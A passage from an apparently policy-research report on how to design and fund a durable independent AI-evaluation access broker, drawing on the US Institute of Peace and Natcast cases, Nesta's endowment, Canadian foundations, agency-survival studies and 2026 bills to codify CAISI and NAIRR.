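In July 2025 the full appeals court refused to reconsider the suspension, and in September the court paused the appeal to wait for *Slaughter*. The ousted leaders then argued that the delay endangered the institute's assets, but in November the judges again refused to restore any of Howell's ruling, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson*. *Pippenger v. U.S. DOGE Service* (Chen and Puhala, 2025) reported that a separate lawsuit by staff, partner organizations and a donor was also on hold.

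The June 2026 decision in *Slaughter* ended removal protection for officials who exercise executive power, which undermined Howell's second argument. Her first argument may survive, because the Supreme Court left open whether an office without such power could be protected. It helps the institute's case that it cannot order private parties to do anything. However, its work abroad touches on foreign policy, where courts tend to give presidents more freedom.

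The court had apparently not decided the appeal by early December 2026. On 17 November, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that a panel of the same court was considering the removal of members of two obscure government boards. The panel's decision could show how *Slaughter* applies to small bodies. Even if the institute wins, it will have to rebuild after more than a year without most of its staff.

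### Where the protections differed

| | Natcast | US Institute of Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the board | A committee that the Commerce Department picked | The president and Senate chose 12 members; three officials sat automatically |
| Who held the assets | The government still held over 99% of the promised money | The institute owned its building and endowment |
| What the governing documents let the government do | Approve some projects and end the agreement for certain reasons | Remove board members under set conditions and comment on budget requests |
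| Federal share of income | Virtually all | Most money for programmes, since private gifts could pay only for facilities and hospitality |

Natcast's board was harder to take over than the institute's. The administration never replaced Natcast's trustees, and didn't need to once it had stopped paying Natcast. The institute owned valuable property, but whoever controlled its board could give that property away.

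The three automatic seats made the institute easier to take over because, after the dismissals, the only board members left were officials who worked for the president. The statute defined a quorum as a majority of the board's members, and the administration evidently treated three as enough. A rule requiring at least eight members to be present would have made it much harder for those officials to lawfully appoint a new president of the institute or transfer the building. The rule might not have stopped anyone from entering the building, but it would have given the ousted leaders a claim that did not depend on whether Congress could limit dismissals.

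Another clause in the founding law sends all the institute's assets to the Treasury if it closes, including private donations. A broker's founding law could instead send privately donated assets to a university or another research charity, so a government would gain less from closing the broker. Congress would probably still want its own contributions back.

### How a court would classify a broker

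A court could treat a broker as part of the government even if its founding law called it private. Congress had declared that Amtrak, the national passenger railway, was not a government agency, but in 1995 the Supreme Court held that it was part of the government for the purpose of constitutional rights. The Court ruled this way because Congress had created Amtrak by a special law to pursue public goals, and the government had kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors.

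It would therefore matter a great deal who appoints a broker's board. If the president appointed most of the members, a court would probably treat the broker as part of the government. Having the comptroller general appoint the board, as at PCORI, limits the president's influence, but the appointments still come from the government. A broker whose board chose its own successors would look much more private.

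A court would also consider how the broker began. If researchers founded it and later won a NIST contract, the government would struggle to argue that NIST had established it. But if NIST wrote the bylaws and picked the people who chose the trustees, the broker would need specific permission from Congress.

Whether the president must control the broker could then depend on what it does. Testing models and publishing results look the least like executive power, but working with other countries adds a risk. Training foreign evaluators or negotiating shared testing standards might serve researchers well, but the "soft power" argument used against the institute would then apply to the broker too.

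Smaller details can make an institution look private or governmental. When Howell refused the emergency order, she noted that the institute's employees were not federal employees for most purposes, which made it look private, but also that the freedom of information law covered it and that it could award grants with public money. A broker should probably accept disclosure rules even if they make it look more governmental, since researchers need to know how it selects projects and a court would be unlikely to decide the case on that point alone.

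Natcast's dependence on federal money was part of the case for treating it as a government agency, and it also meant that Natcast could not survive without the government's payments. A broker with several funders, preferably not including the developers it tests, would have a better claim to be private and could keep paying its staff while it defended that claim in court.

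## Nesta and the use of an endowment

Natcast closed within months because the government still held nearly all the money it had promised. An institution with an endowment avoids that danger because it owns its capital and spends the returns. The National Endowment for Science, Technology and the Arts (NESTA, now written Nesta), a British body that began by funding inventors and artists, received its endowment from lottery money in 1998. It still operates, although ministers abolished it as a public body in 2012. *The National Trust for Talent?* (Oakley, Hesmondhalgh and colleagues, 2014) notes that many other creations of Tony Blair's government, such as the Film Council, did not survive.

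### A public body with its own capital

The idea for Nesta came from Rory Coonan, an Arts Council official who wanted a fund for risky projects outside the Treasury's control. Before the 1997 election, Blair described it as an independent charity, and a Labour working group hoped to raise more than £1 billion. The government instead created a public body with much less money. Oakley and colleagues put the original endowment at £200 million, while Nesta puts it at £250 million on its website, plus £75 million from 2006. Neither account is easy to reconcile with the UK Government's *National Endowment for Science, Technology and the Arts (Increase of Endowment) Order* (2003), which allowed an increase of £95 million.

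Under the UK's *National Lottery Act 1998*, NESTA could decide how to spend the returns, but it needed a minister's approval to spend any of the capital. It had to hand the capital to the National Debt Commissioners, who invested it on NESTA's instructions unless a minister directed otherwise. Ministers appointed the trustees and could give binding directions about NESTA's investments, property and administrative costs. If NESTA disobeyed, a minister could demand a payment as large as the entire endowment.

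The Act did make the money less tempting to take. Any such payment had to go back to the lottery's distribution fund, so a chancellor could not simply use it to cover a budget shortfall. A broker's founding law could include a similar rule.

### How Nesta left the public sector

In October 2010 a new Conservative-led coalition announced a review of public bodies. It decided that NESTA did valuable work but did not need to be part of the state. NESTA's founding statute gave it little protection, because Parliament passed another law in 2011 that let ministers abolish listed bodies, including NESTA, by order. One member of the House of Lords proposed removing NESTA from the list, then withdrew the amendment. The order abolishing NESTA took effect on 1 April 2012.

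NESTA's staff and most of its property went to a new charity, Nesta. The endowment, then worth £321 million, went to a separate charitable trust with Nesta as its only trustee. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Explanatory Memorandum* (2012) says they were separated because the endowment had to stay on the government's books when Nesta left the public sector. Most of the capital was in government bonds and counted as a public asset when statisticians calculated the national debt, so moving it out of the public sector would have made the debt look larger.

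Ministers also kept the right to appoint a "protector" for the trust. According to the department's announcement, *Nesta becomes an independent charity* (2012), the protector must ensure that the trust is run with integrity and follows proper procedures. The first was a charity lawyer, appointed for five years at £5,000 a year. The technology secretary still made the appointment in 2025, according to the trust's accounts (Nesta Trust, 2025).

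The change took away most of the government's control. Ministers stopped appointing Nesta's board and lost the power to give it financial directions. They had approved the trust's purposes, but these were broad enough to cover research and innovation in almost any field. The protector's duties concern honesty and procedure, so they give a minister no obvious way to choose Nesta's projects.

Because Nesta is the only trustee, anyone who gained control of its board would also control the endowment, subject to charity law and the protector. Trump's appointees used their control of the US Institute of Peace's board to give away its headquarters. A broker could reduce this risk by having a separate trustee hold the capital and release money only for the broker's stated work.

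Nesta's survival shows that an endowment can make it easier for a government to make an institution independent. Without capital, the new charity would have needed a grant from the same ministers who were trying to shrink the public sector. But these ministers wanted Nesta's work to continue, so the case is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a government wanted to stop an endowed institution's work, especially if that government still had the powers in the 1998 Act.

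### Four chief executives, four missions

The endowment did not protect Nesta's original purpose. Under its first chief executive, Jeremy Newton, Nesta gave fellowships of £25,000 to £75,000 to promising people and helped inventors develop products. By 2002 it had spent £5.3 million on 94 awards for inventions and innovation.

Jonathan Kestenbaum, who took over in 2005, doubted that lone inventors did much for economic growth. He ended the fellowships, set up a venture capital fund and expanded research on innovation policy. Geoff Mulgan, the third chief executive, turned Nesta towards social problems after it became a charity. Under Ravi Gurumurthy, who arrived in December 2019, Nesta bought BIT, a behavioural science consultancy. According to its *Annual report and accounts* (2025), Nesta's aims up to 2030 are to improve the life chances of children from poorer families, halve obesity and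 cut household carbon emissions.

These may be better uses of the money than the original ones, but someone who gave money in 1998 to support artists and inventors would hardly recognize them. Oakley and colleagues argue that Nesta's autonomy made it unusually sensitive to changes in staff, particularly the chief executive. Few organized groups had enough of a stake in the original mission to defend it.

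An AI broker could drift in the same way. Publishing reports on AI policy is much easier than negotiating access with companies that may refuse, so a new director might prefer it. The trust deed could require the trustee to spend most of the money on testing models or arranging access for outside researchers. It should define those activities broadly enough to cover future AI systems, because the trustee would otherwise end up paying for work that no longer mattered.

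### How much capital a broker would need

For a permanent endowment, the basic calculation is:

capital = annual budget ÷ payout rate

The payout rate is the share of its endowment that an institution spends each year. At a 4% payout rate, a broker that spends $10 million a year, about what Congress gave the American testing office, needs an endowment of $250 million ($10 million ÷ 0.04). A broker that spends $80 million a year, roughly the budget planned for UK AISI in 2025, needs $2 billion.

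A 4% payout does not mean that a 4% return is enough. If the investments earn exactly 4% and the broker spends all of it, the budget stays at $10 million while prices rise. With 3% inflation, it would lose half its purchasing power in about 23 years. To keep up, the fund would have to earn about 7% and reinvest the difference. More generally, if returns are r and costs grow at a rate g, the capital required is:

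capital = first year's cost ÷ (r − g)

This works only if returns are higher than cost growth. If costs grew faster than returns forever, no endowment would be large enough.

A spend-down fund is cheaper because it uses up its capital by a planned date. Suppose the broker pays its costs at the end of each year for ten years. The last $10 million requires only $6.8 million today, because the money can grow at 4% until it is needed. Adding up the sums for all ten years gives:

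capital = C × [1 − (1 + r)^−n] ÷ r

Here C is the yearly cost and n is the number of years. With C at $10 million, r at 0.04 and n at 10, the answer is about $81 million. If costs start at $10 million and then grow by 10% a year, the formula becomes:

capital = C × [((1 + g) ÷ (1 + r))^n − 1] ÷ (g − r)

With g at 0.10, the broker needs about $125 million, and its budget in the tenth year is $23.6 million. The table gives the capital required in millions of dollars.

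| First year's budget | Permanent, 4% payout | Ten years, level costs | Ten years, costs growing 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 81 | 125 |
| 80 | 2,000 | 649 | 1,003 |

A donor who could endow a permanent budget of $10 million a year could instead give the broker about $31 million a year for a decade. That is a strong argument for spending down the endowment, since nobody knows what kind of access researchers will need in the 2040s. Ten years would also carry the broker through at least two American presidential elections. Its supporters would have to raise more money after that, but until then the broker, unlike PCORI, would have its capital in its own account.

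Nesta's early income shows why a broker should not commit all of its forecast income. Nesta's founders expected about £12 million a year from investments, but by 2002 it was receiving only about £8 million. On an endowment of £200 million, that is 4% a year instead of the expected 6%. A broker that had hired staff based on the higher figure would have had to cut a third of its budget or spend some of its capital.

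### Why testing costs may outgrow returns

The 10% growth rate is an assumption, but there are good reasons to expect testing costs to rise quickly. A broker has to compete with AI companies for staff and keep testing the newest models. UK AISI's tests have shown that the cyber tasks these models can complete are quickly getting longer, and longer tasks usually take more computing power to run and more expert time to design and check. If developers release models more often, the broker must also repeat this work more often.

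Some costs will fall, because computing power for a given task gets cheaper and AI agents can do part of the testing. A broker could also test fewer models or run fewer trials of each. But it can't save money by reusing last year's tests if the latest models pass all of them.

How long a supposedly permanent fund lasts depends heavily on the assumed growth rate of its costs. With a 4% return and costs growing at 10%, the $250 million endowment would run out in its 17th year. The *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* of the Esmée Fairbairn Foundation, a large British grant-maker, reports a 9.4% return for that year. Even if the broker earned that much every year, which is unlikely, its money would last only about 25 years.

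If costs do grow this fast, the trustees could keep the payout at 4% and accept that the broker will do less each year. They could also use the endowment to pay for core staff and seek separate funding for large tests. A government could still cut the funding for those tests, but the broker would keep the people who know how to run them.

### The Canadian foundations

The main objection to endowments is that money paid up front escapes later scrutiny. Canada tested this on a large scale from 1997, when its government began funding nonprofit foundations that supported research, scholarships and other public purposes. Most of these foundations were spend-down funds. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Accountability of Foundations* (2005) reports that the foundations had received about C$9.1 billion by March 2004 and still held about C$7.7 billion of it. Only C$389 million of the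 money received was in endowments that could spend nothing but their earnings.

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Placing the Public's Money Beyond Parliament's Reach* (2002) had first set out the objection in full. A lump sum "effectively exempted" a foundation from the review Parliament carries out when it votes money every year. Ministers appointed only a minority of the directors and had few ways to intervene if a foundation performed badly or the country's needs changed. The auditor general could examine how a department set up a foundation but not what the foundation did with the money. In one case, the government paid a foundation $50 million before Parliament had explicitly approved either the project or the funding.

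The auditor general also suspected that accounting had influenced the design. The government recorded each payment as spending straight away, which reduced its reported surplus, even though the foundations would keep most of the money for years. In Britain, the treatment of public debt later influenced where Nesta's capital went.

In its 2005 reply to a parliamentary committee, the Government of Canada said foundations needed the money up front to plan for the long term, promise grants over several years and attract other funders. It rejected a proposal to let ministers redirect the money when policy changed. It argued that the funding agreements were contracts, and that a power to rewrite them would create uncertainty and suggest that the government controlled the foundations. It said it would try to renegotiate if circumstances changed.

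The government conceded on auditing. A 2005 law let the auditor general examine the performance of foundations that had received at least $100 million within five years. She later told a parliamentary committee that her concerns were "largely addressed", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

This was a sensible compromise that a broker could adopt. An auditor who can publish a report on waste or favouritism does not need the power to choose which models the broker tests. But audits don't fully answer the objection, because a later parliament might consider the broker honest and efficient and still want to spend the money elsewhere. A fund that ends after ten years at least gives elected politicians another chance to decide.

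Up-front money also gave the foundations less independence than it seemed to. The Canada Foundation for Innovation, the largest of them, received its $3.65 billion in five payments, and the government could change the terms whenever it added money. A broker whose endowment was too small would face the same pressure each time it asked for more.

### AI institutions without endowments

As of late 2026, no AI access or evaluation body appears to have had an endowment. Two of the newer private funds are far too small to serve as one. The Decoder reported that AVERI, an institute that campaigns for independent audits of AI models, raised $7.5 million, which would provide $300,000 a year at a 4% payout. The AI Safety Fund, which developers and philanthropists set up in 2023 to support research and independent evaluations, has just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement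 of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

The closest proposal is in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026), which suggests that AI companies and foundations give $250 million to endow a new institute for research on AI governance. The institute would spend about $12 million a year, or 4.8% of the endowment. At a 4% payout, it would need $300 million. Donors would have no seats on the board, no veto and no right to take their money back.

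Wallsten also wants the institute to be independent of any university. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied risks from AI, had a grant of up to £13.3 million, but the faculty that housed it froze its fundraising in 2020 and the institute closed in 2024. A broker would have the same problem if a host institution controlled its hiring or bank account.

Wallsten's institute would not need access to companies' models, so its donors would have little power over it once they had paid. A broker would need that access, so a company that disliked a broker's report could refuse to provide its next model, even though it could not take back its donation.

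## Whether insulated agencies last longer, and the case against insulation

Nesta outlived the government that created it and Natcast did not, but a few cases can't show how much an institution's design usually matters. Political scientists who recorded when hundreds of American federal agencies began and ended found that agencies with more protection from the president lasted longer. However, their data on agencies stop in 1997, and an agency counts as alive even if a government has changed its mission or emptied its board.

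### How often agencies close

Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* compared the agencies inside executive departments in 1923 and 1973. Of the 421 he examined, only 27 had closed. Lewis (2002) objects in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that this method misses many closures. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 would appear on neither list. The agencies found only in 1973 were all open by definition, so including them in the total makes closure look rarer than it was. Of the agencies that existed in 1923, about 15% had closed by 1973.

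Lewis instead used the government's official directory to list the agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Of these 426 agencies, 251 (59%) had ended by the close of 1997. Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59%, but the original article gives 62%.

To find out what made closure more likely, Lewis estimated the hazard rate, the chance that an agency closes in a given year if it has survived until then. If 100 agencies open together and five close in the first year, the hazard rate for that year is 5%. If another five close in the second year, the rate is about 5.3%, because only 95 were left.

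An agency's hazard rate, roughly its yearly risk of closing, was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. A 3% risk would become 5%. The rate roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress, and more than tripled after full control of both passed from one party to the other. Agencies created by Congress through statute were about half as likely to close as those created by the executive.

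Two of the agencies that closed did work similar to a model evaluator's. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics annoyed members of Congress with unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices, and its community survey in Mississippi angered Southern conservatives. President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished the bureau. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science and belonged to the legislative branch, so no president could close it, but a new Republican majority in Congress closed it in 1995. The party's leaders presented this as a saving, but *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) reports that many Republicans resented the office's move into subjects such as health care.

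### Which protections went with longer lives

In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) asked whether agencies that Congress had shielded from the president lasted longer. He used nearly the same data and recorded which protections each agency had. His model predicts the logarithm of an agency's lifetime, so a coefficient *b* multiplies the typical lifetime by e^*b*. The coefficient for a founding statute is 0.49, so an agency with a statute typically lasted about 60% longer than a similar one without (e^0.49 is about 1.6). The table converts the other coefficients in the same way.

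| Feature | Share of agencies | Typical lifetime multiplied by | Estimated chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | 42% | 1.6 | 20 to 30 percentage points higher |
| Exemption from OMB's normal budget review | 9% | 4.1 | About 60%, against 20% without it |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 14% | 1.5 | About 35%, against 25% without them |
| Party-balance rule | 5% | 3.2 | More than twice as high |
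| Board or commission in charge | – | 0.5 | About a third as high |

The data cover only 52 years, so very few agencies could have reached the age of 50, and the last column relies heavily on the model's assumptions. Lewis also studied exemption from a procedure that once let presidents reorganize agencies unless Congress objected. This exemption had the largest estimated effect, but only one exempt agency had closed, and presidents lost the procedure in the 1980s.

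The apparently large effect of exemption from OMB's review is hard to interpret because Lewis's exempt group included every government corporation, such as Amtrak, and every agency in the legislative and judicial branches. Some of these bodies also earned their own income. Their long lives may owe more to separate legal status or independent money than to who reviewed their budget requests.

Fixed terms had the weakest effect of the protections, and Lewis could not rule out, by the usual statistical standards, that they made no difference. He also cites Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast's study of the National Labor Relations Board, whose members serve fixed terms. They found that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the board through ordinary appointments.

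A board with fixed terms may not help an access broker last. By the combined coefficients, an agency with both typically lasted about 77% as long as one with a single head and no fixed term. An agency that also had a party-balance rule typically lasted about 2.5 times as long as the single-head agency. The National Science Board had fixed terms but no such rule. A broker could copy the more durable combination, but only 23 agencies in the data had party-balance rules, and the data predate *Slaughter*, which made it easier for presidents to dismiss members from the other party.

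### How the risk changes with age

Carpenter and Lewis expected an agency's risk of being closed to start low, rise, and then fall. Politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare events, such as a scandal or an obvious failure, and they wait for more evidence because closing one is expensive and hard to reverse. The risk should rise as bad news arrives, then fall because the agencies still open have mostly avoided serious trouble. An older theory held that agencies are most vulnerable when they are new and become safer as they build up allies.

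To test this, Carpenter and Lewis removed temporary agencies from the data, leaving 398, of which 227 had closed. The risk of closure did rise and then fall, but the timing of the peak is uncertain. It came about five years after an agency's creation in the raw data, but the article's conclusion gives 12 years as the best estimate. The American testing office and UK AISI were both created in November 2023, so they will turn five in November 2028, when the United States next elects a president.

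Agencies were less likely to close when the federal deficit was large. Closure costs money at first, because the government has to pay severance and move the work elsewhere. This is only mildly reassuring for a broker, because Carpenter and Lewis, who considered such cases rare, did not count agencies that lost so much funding that they could no longer do their work.

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracked federal programmes instead of agencies, and covered restructurings and funding changes as well as closures. The study included 2,059 programmes, all established between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Congress was most likely to change, cut or end a programme when its party make-up differed substantially from that of the Congress that had created the programme.

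The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that, in this study, a programme had a 4% to 5% chance of "mutating or dying" in each of its first ten years, or 34% to 40% over the decade. Not all of these were losses, because a change can also improve a programme. But counting changes as well as closures suits a broker better than counting closures alone, because a broker can stop serving researchers without closing.

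### Design or popularity

These studies show that protected agencies tended to last longer, but they don't prove that protection was the cause. A popular agency might win a strong founding law and then last because it remained popular. No data existed on how much support each agency had from the people it served, so Lewis instead controlled for the type of work each agency did and for whether different parties controlled Congress and the presidency when it began. Regulators were almost twice as likely as other agencies to last 50 years, even after he controlled for their design, so the politics around an agency probably matter a good deal.

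Lewis's figures could also understate how much insulation helped agencies survive. He says Congress insulates agencies mainly when it expects to disagree with the current president or a later one, so protected agencies may start with more powerful enemies than unprotected ones.

Lewis argues that protected agencies last longer because they stay closer to what Congress wants, which gives Congress less reason to close them. He had to assume they stay closer, because nobody had measured the policies of hundreds of agencies on a common scale. The evidence that agencies created by statute last longer is easier to accept, because a president normally needs Congress to abolish one.

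The definition of closure is a bigger problem for anyone applying these results to AI brokers. Lewis did not count an agency as closed if it had only changed its name or moved whole to another department. The American testing office would probably count as a survivor after its two renamings, and so would the National Science Board, even with no members. Some closures, however, were victories for an agency's supporters. For example, four narcotics agencies closed when the government created a single, stronger one to enforce drug laws.

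The data also leave out the agencies that most resemble a broker. Lewis excluded research institutions, semi-official bodies and offices too small for the government directory. He names the US Institute of Peace among the exclusions.

The record is also old. Between 1946 and 1997, presidents seldom tested the legal limits on dismissing board members or closing agencies without Congress. The figures for fixed terms and party-balance rules therefore reflect presidents' restraint as well as the rules. The removals of 2025 and 2026 showed how much these protections had depended on that restraint.

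The finding about one-party control fits recent events better. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress when they cancelled public broadcasting funding. From January 2027 a Democratic Senate will be able to block laws that close institutions, but not delayed payments or most dismissals.

### Why governments try to bind their successors

Lewis sets out two theories of why politicians insulate agencies. The political scientist Terry Moe argues that a coalition in power expects to lose an election eventually and wants its policies to outlast the defeat. Its supporters value a policy less if they think it will be short-lived, so the coalition gains from making its policies harder to undo.

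Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast begin with a bargain between Congress and the president. Both might gain from a new policy, but each fears that the other will later change it alone. A bare promise not to do so gives little assurance. The two sides can agree if a law makes the promise hard to break, which economists call a credible commitment.

The same reasoning applies to AI developers and researchers. Suppose a developer spends $4 million on a secure system for a broker's testers, and the flaws they find save it $1 million a year while the terms of access stay the same. If there is a constant yearly risk that a government will change the terms, they last on average for:

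expected years = 1 ÷ yearly risk

If the annual risk is 25%, the terms last four years on average and the developer only breaks even. If it is 10%, they last ten years on average and the system is clearly worth building. A doctoral student whose thesis needs four years of access has a 32% chance of finishing at the higher risk and a 66% chance at the lower one. The numbers are invented, but they show why the same broker could attract much more investment if people expected its rules to last.

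Lewis points to a weakness in both theories. Insulation is meant to protect an agency from a new majority, but that majority can repeal the law that created the insulation. In the United States, insulation works only because passing laws is difficult, and it works best while at least one chamber of Congress or the president wants to keep the agency.

Passing laws is much easier in Britain. Moe and Michael Caldwell argue that legal structures are a poor way to make commitments in two-party parliamentary systems. They say governments there do better to deliver a policy's benefits early, spread them widely and help the beneficiaries organize. The British supercomputer cancellations of 2024 fit this advice, since researchers lost only what ministers had promised but not yet paid for.

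Patashnik's *Putting Trust in the US Budget* (2000) treats American trust funds as another kind of commitment. People who pay a tax reserved for one purpose can argue that Congress owes it to them to spend the money on that purpose, which makes the money more awkward to divert. If AI developers paid a fee to fund a broker, they could use the same argument to defend its funding. They might also argue that paying entitled them to a say in how the broker tested their models.

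### The democratic objection

Critics of insulation argue first that voters who choose a new government should be able to get new policies, and that an agency the government can't direct may prevent this. Lewis observes that the whole American electorate chooses only the president and vice-president. As protected agencies accumulate, policy stays close to the preferences of moderate legislators whatever voters decide in presidential elections.

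Harry Truman held both views at different times. As a senator in the late 1930s, he wanted an independent commission to regulate waterways and said that transportation "should be no political football". As president, he found transport policy incoherent because separate agencies each controlled part of it, and came to support a single department.

Defenders of insulation can answer that voters also elect the legislature, which made the protective law and can repeal it. In the United States this is a good answer to complaints that the president lacks control. When Congress cancelled the broadcasting money, its members voted in public, so voters could see who was responsible. By contrast, the White House dismissed the science board by e-mail, and nobody had to defend a vote. In Britain the answer is weaker, because the same party usually controls the government and the House of Commons.

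Credible commitment is a second answer, but it justifies less than its supporters sometimes suggest. Developers need confidence that a broker will keep their secrets and follow a known procedure before it publishes. Researchers need to know that a project won't lose access halfway through. These needs justify protecting the terms of existing agreements and the rules for choosing projects from change. They don't justify stopping a new government from openly asking for more work on biological weapons and less on bias, as long as it lets existing projects finish. Commitment can also benefit companies too much, because insulation would preserve the first rules even if they were too lenient.

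The second complaint is that this year's taxpayers fund the institution, so this year's legislature should decide whether it deserves the money. Canada's auditor general made this criticism of foundations that received their money up front. The usual reply is to require audits and regular public reports, but these work only if somebody can act on them. If an endowed broker's board chose its own successors, a damning audit might change nothing.

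A guarantee of $10 million a year would barely constrain a future American government, but supporters of many other programmes could make the same case, and each guarantee would leave less for later legislatures to decide. Lewis describes the same effect in the control of agencies, where decisions that each look reasonable add up to a government that a president can't manage. A broker's supporters therefore need to explain why it deserves more protection than an ordinary research programme. Their best argument is that a broker may publish findings that embarrass the government or a company the government favours.

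The last part of the objection is that an agency's mission can go out of date. A broker with a guaranteed income could keep arranging a kind of access that researchers no longer need, and AI changes quickly enough to make this likely within a decade. Lewis's figures are a poor defence against this because they measure how long agencies survive, and a useless agency with strong protections would also tend to survive.

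An expiry date forces a decision, but it also makes divided government a danger to the broker. One of the main findings about survival is that agencies are normally safer when different parties control Congress and the presidency, because both parties must agree to close one. If the broker's law expires, they must instead agree to keep the broker. A five-year limit would also put the first renewal near the age at which agencies were most likely to close in the raw data.

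Congress could avoid this by scheduling a review instead. After, say, seven years, an outside panel would report on whether researchers still used the broker, and the law would guarantee a vote in both chambers on the broker's mission. If the vote failed or the chambers disagreed, the broker would continue under its existing rules.

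## The 2026 proposals to write access institutions into law

In Lewis's data, agencies with a founding statute typically lasted about 60% longer than similar agencies without one. CAISI and NAIRR have no founding statute, and in 2026 members of both parties introduced bills to give them one. None of the bills appears to have passed either chamber by early December. They mostly protect against abolition, which no administration has tried, and offer much less protection against the loss of directors and the halt in publication that have already happened at CAISI.

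### The bills and how far they got

The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, made the most progress of the bills for the testing office. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026. The committee worked from its replacement text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), and added three amendments. The bill would establish the office in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, the office's fourth name since 2023.

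By the same vote, the committee approved the House version of the CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385), which would put NAIRR into law. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on that bill after the committee's vote, and Modern Action's *AI Security and Innovation Act* lists none on the other bill.

Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, leads two similar bills in the Senate, both with Democratic co-sponsors. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in February as S. 3952, covers the testing office. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), introduced in April as S. 4441, covers NAIRR. Both went to the Senate Commerce Committee and apparently stayed there. AIP's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists no action on the NAIRR bill beyond its introduction.

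On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also published a much larger draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would write both institutions into law, regulate frontier developers and override state laws on AI model development for three years. The 269-page discussion draft was meant to collect comments before a formal bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

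House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In July Obernolte introduced the rules for developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan among the co-sponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The combined draft has apparently not been introduced.

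Bills that have not become law lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Earlier versions lapsed in the same way. The House committee approved a similar bill for the testing office in September 2024, according to Congress Docket (2024), and a Senate committee sent the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2024) to the full chamber that December.

The sponsors' best chance before January is probably to attach their text to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway. Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which most of these bills would amend, as part of an annual defence law.

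The table compares the five texts. The first three concern the testing office and the last two concern NAIRR.

| Text | Who appoints the head | Reports it must publish | Yearly sum authorized | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | Commerce secretary, through NIST's director | None on its evaluations | $20 million, 2027–2032 | 5 years |
| Great American AI Act draft | Commerce secretary | Summaries of audit findings | $100 million, 2027–2029, plus fees | 3 years |
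| S. 3952 | Not stated | None on its evaluations | None | No expiry |
| H.R. 2385 | Not stated; NSF's director oversees NAIRR | Annual report | None; NAIRR may keep user fees | No expiry |
| S. 4441 | NSF's director | Annual report | None; NAIRR may keep user fees | No expiry |

### Duties and publication

H.R. 9363 would make it harder to change the testing office's mission. The director would have to evaluate models from the United States and from foreign adversaries, set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers, and track how American and foreign models compare. The committee's amendments added standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their outputs, and the study of AI systems that do AI research by themselves. A commerce secretary could not lawfully drop any of these duties by issuing a statement, as Lutnick could in June 2025.

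But officials would still have a lot of discretion. The duties apply mainly to "covered" AI systems, which NIST's director would define, acting through the office's director. Three other officials, including the director of national intelligence, would have to be involved, and the office's director could bring in more agencies. A narrow definition could leave out most of the models that outside researchers care about. The secretary could also keep giving the office more work, such as the existing instruction to oppose foreign regulation.

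The publication clause is even weaker. Under the heading "Optional publication", the director "may" release an evaluation if he or she thinks it appropriate. The halt of June 2026 would probably have been legal under this wording, and a director whom the secretary can dismiss is unlikely to publish against orders.

The bill became weaker on this point before the vote. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), dated 16 June, required the director to publish the standards, guidelines and best practices the office helped develop. The replacement text of 22 June dropped that duty. It also changed "classified and unclassified evaluations" to "classified or unclassified evaluations, as appropriate", which would make it easier to do all the testing in secret. However, the new text required the office to follow the review procedures that NIST's laboratories use for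 their publications, but only as far as the director finds it "practicable and appropriate". Following those procedures could discourage political editing.

Developers would also have some control over publication. The office would need a company's consent to release information the company had given it. This requirement may not cover test results, since they are the office's own work, but a developer could argue that results from an unreleased model reveal information it had shared in confidence.

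The combined draft would put the office in charge of licensing private auditors of frontier developers and require it to publish periodic summaries of their findings. The director could redact the summaries to protect trade secrets, national security or public safety. Researchers would learn less from summaries of many audits than from an evaluation of a named model, but an official who stopped the summaries altogether would be breaking the law.

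Outsiders would also get information that does not pass through the office. Frontier developers would have to publish their own assessments of catastrophic risk by the time they released a model, and could pay up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The federal attorney general could sue, and so could state attorneys general who opted in. A president who lost interest in the rules therefore could not stop all enforcement, which makes this one of the better protections in any of the proposals.

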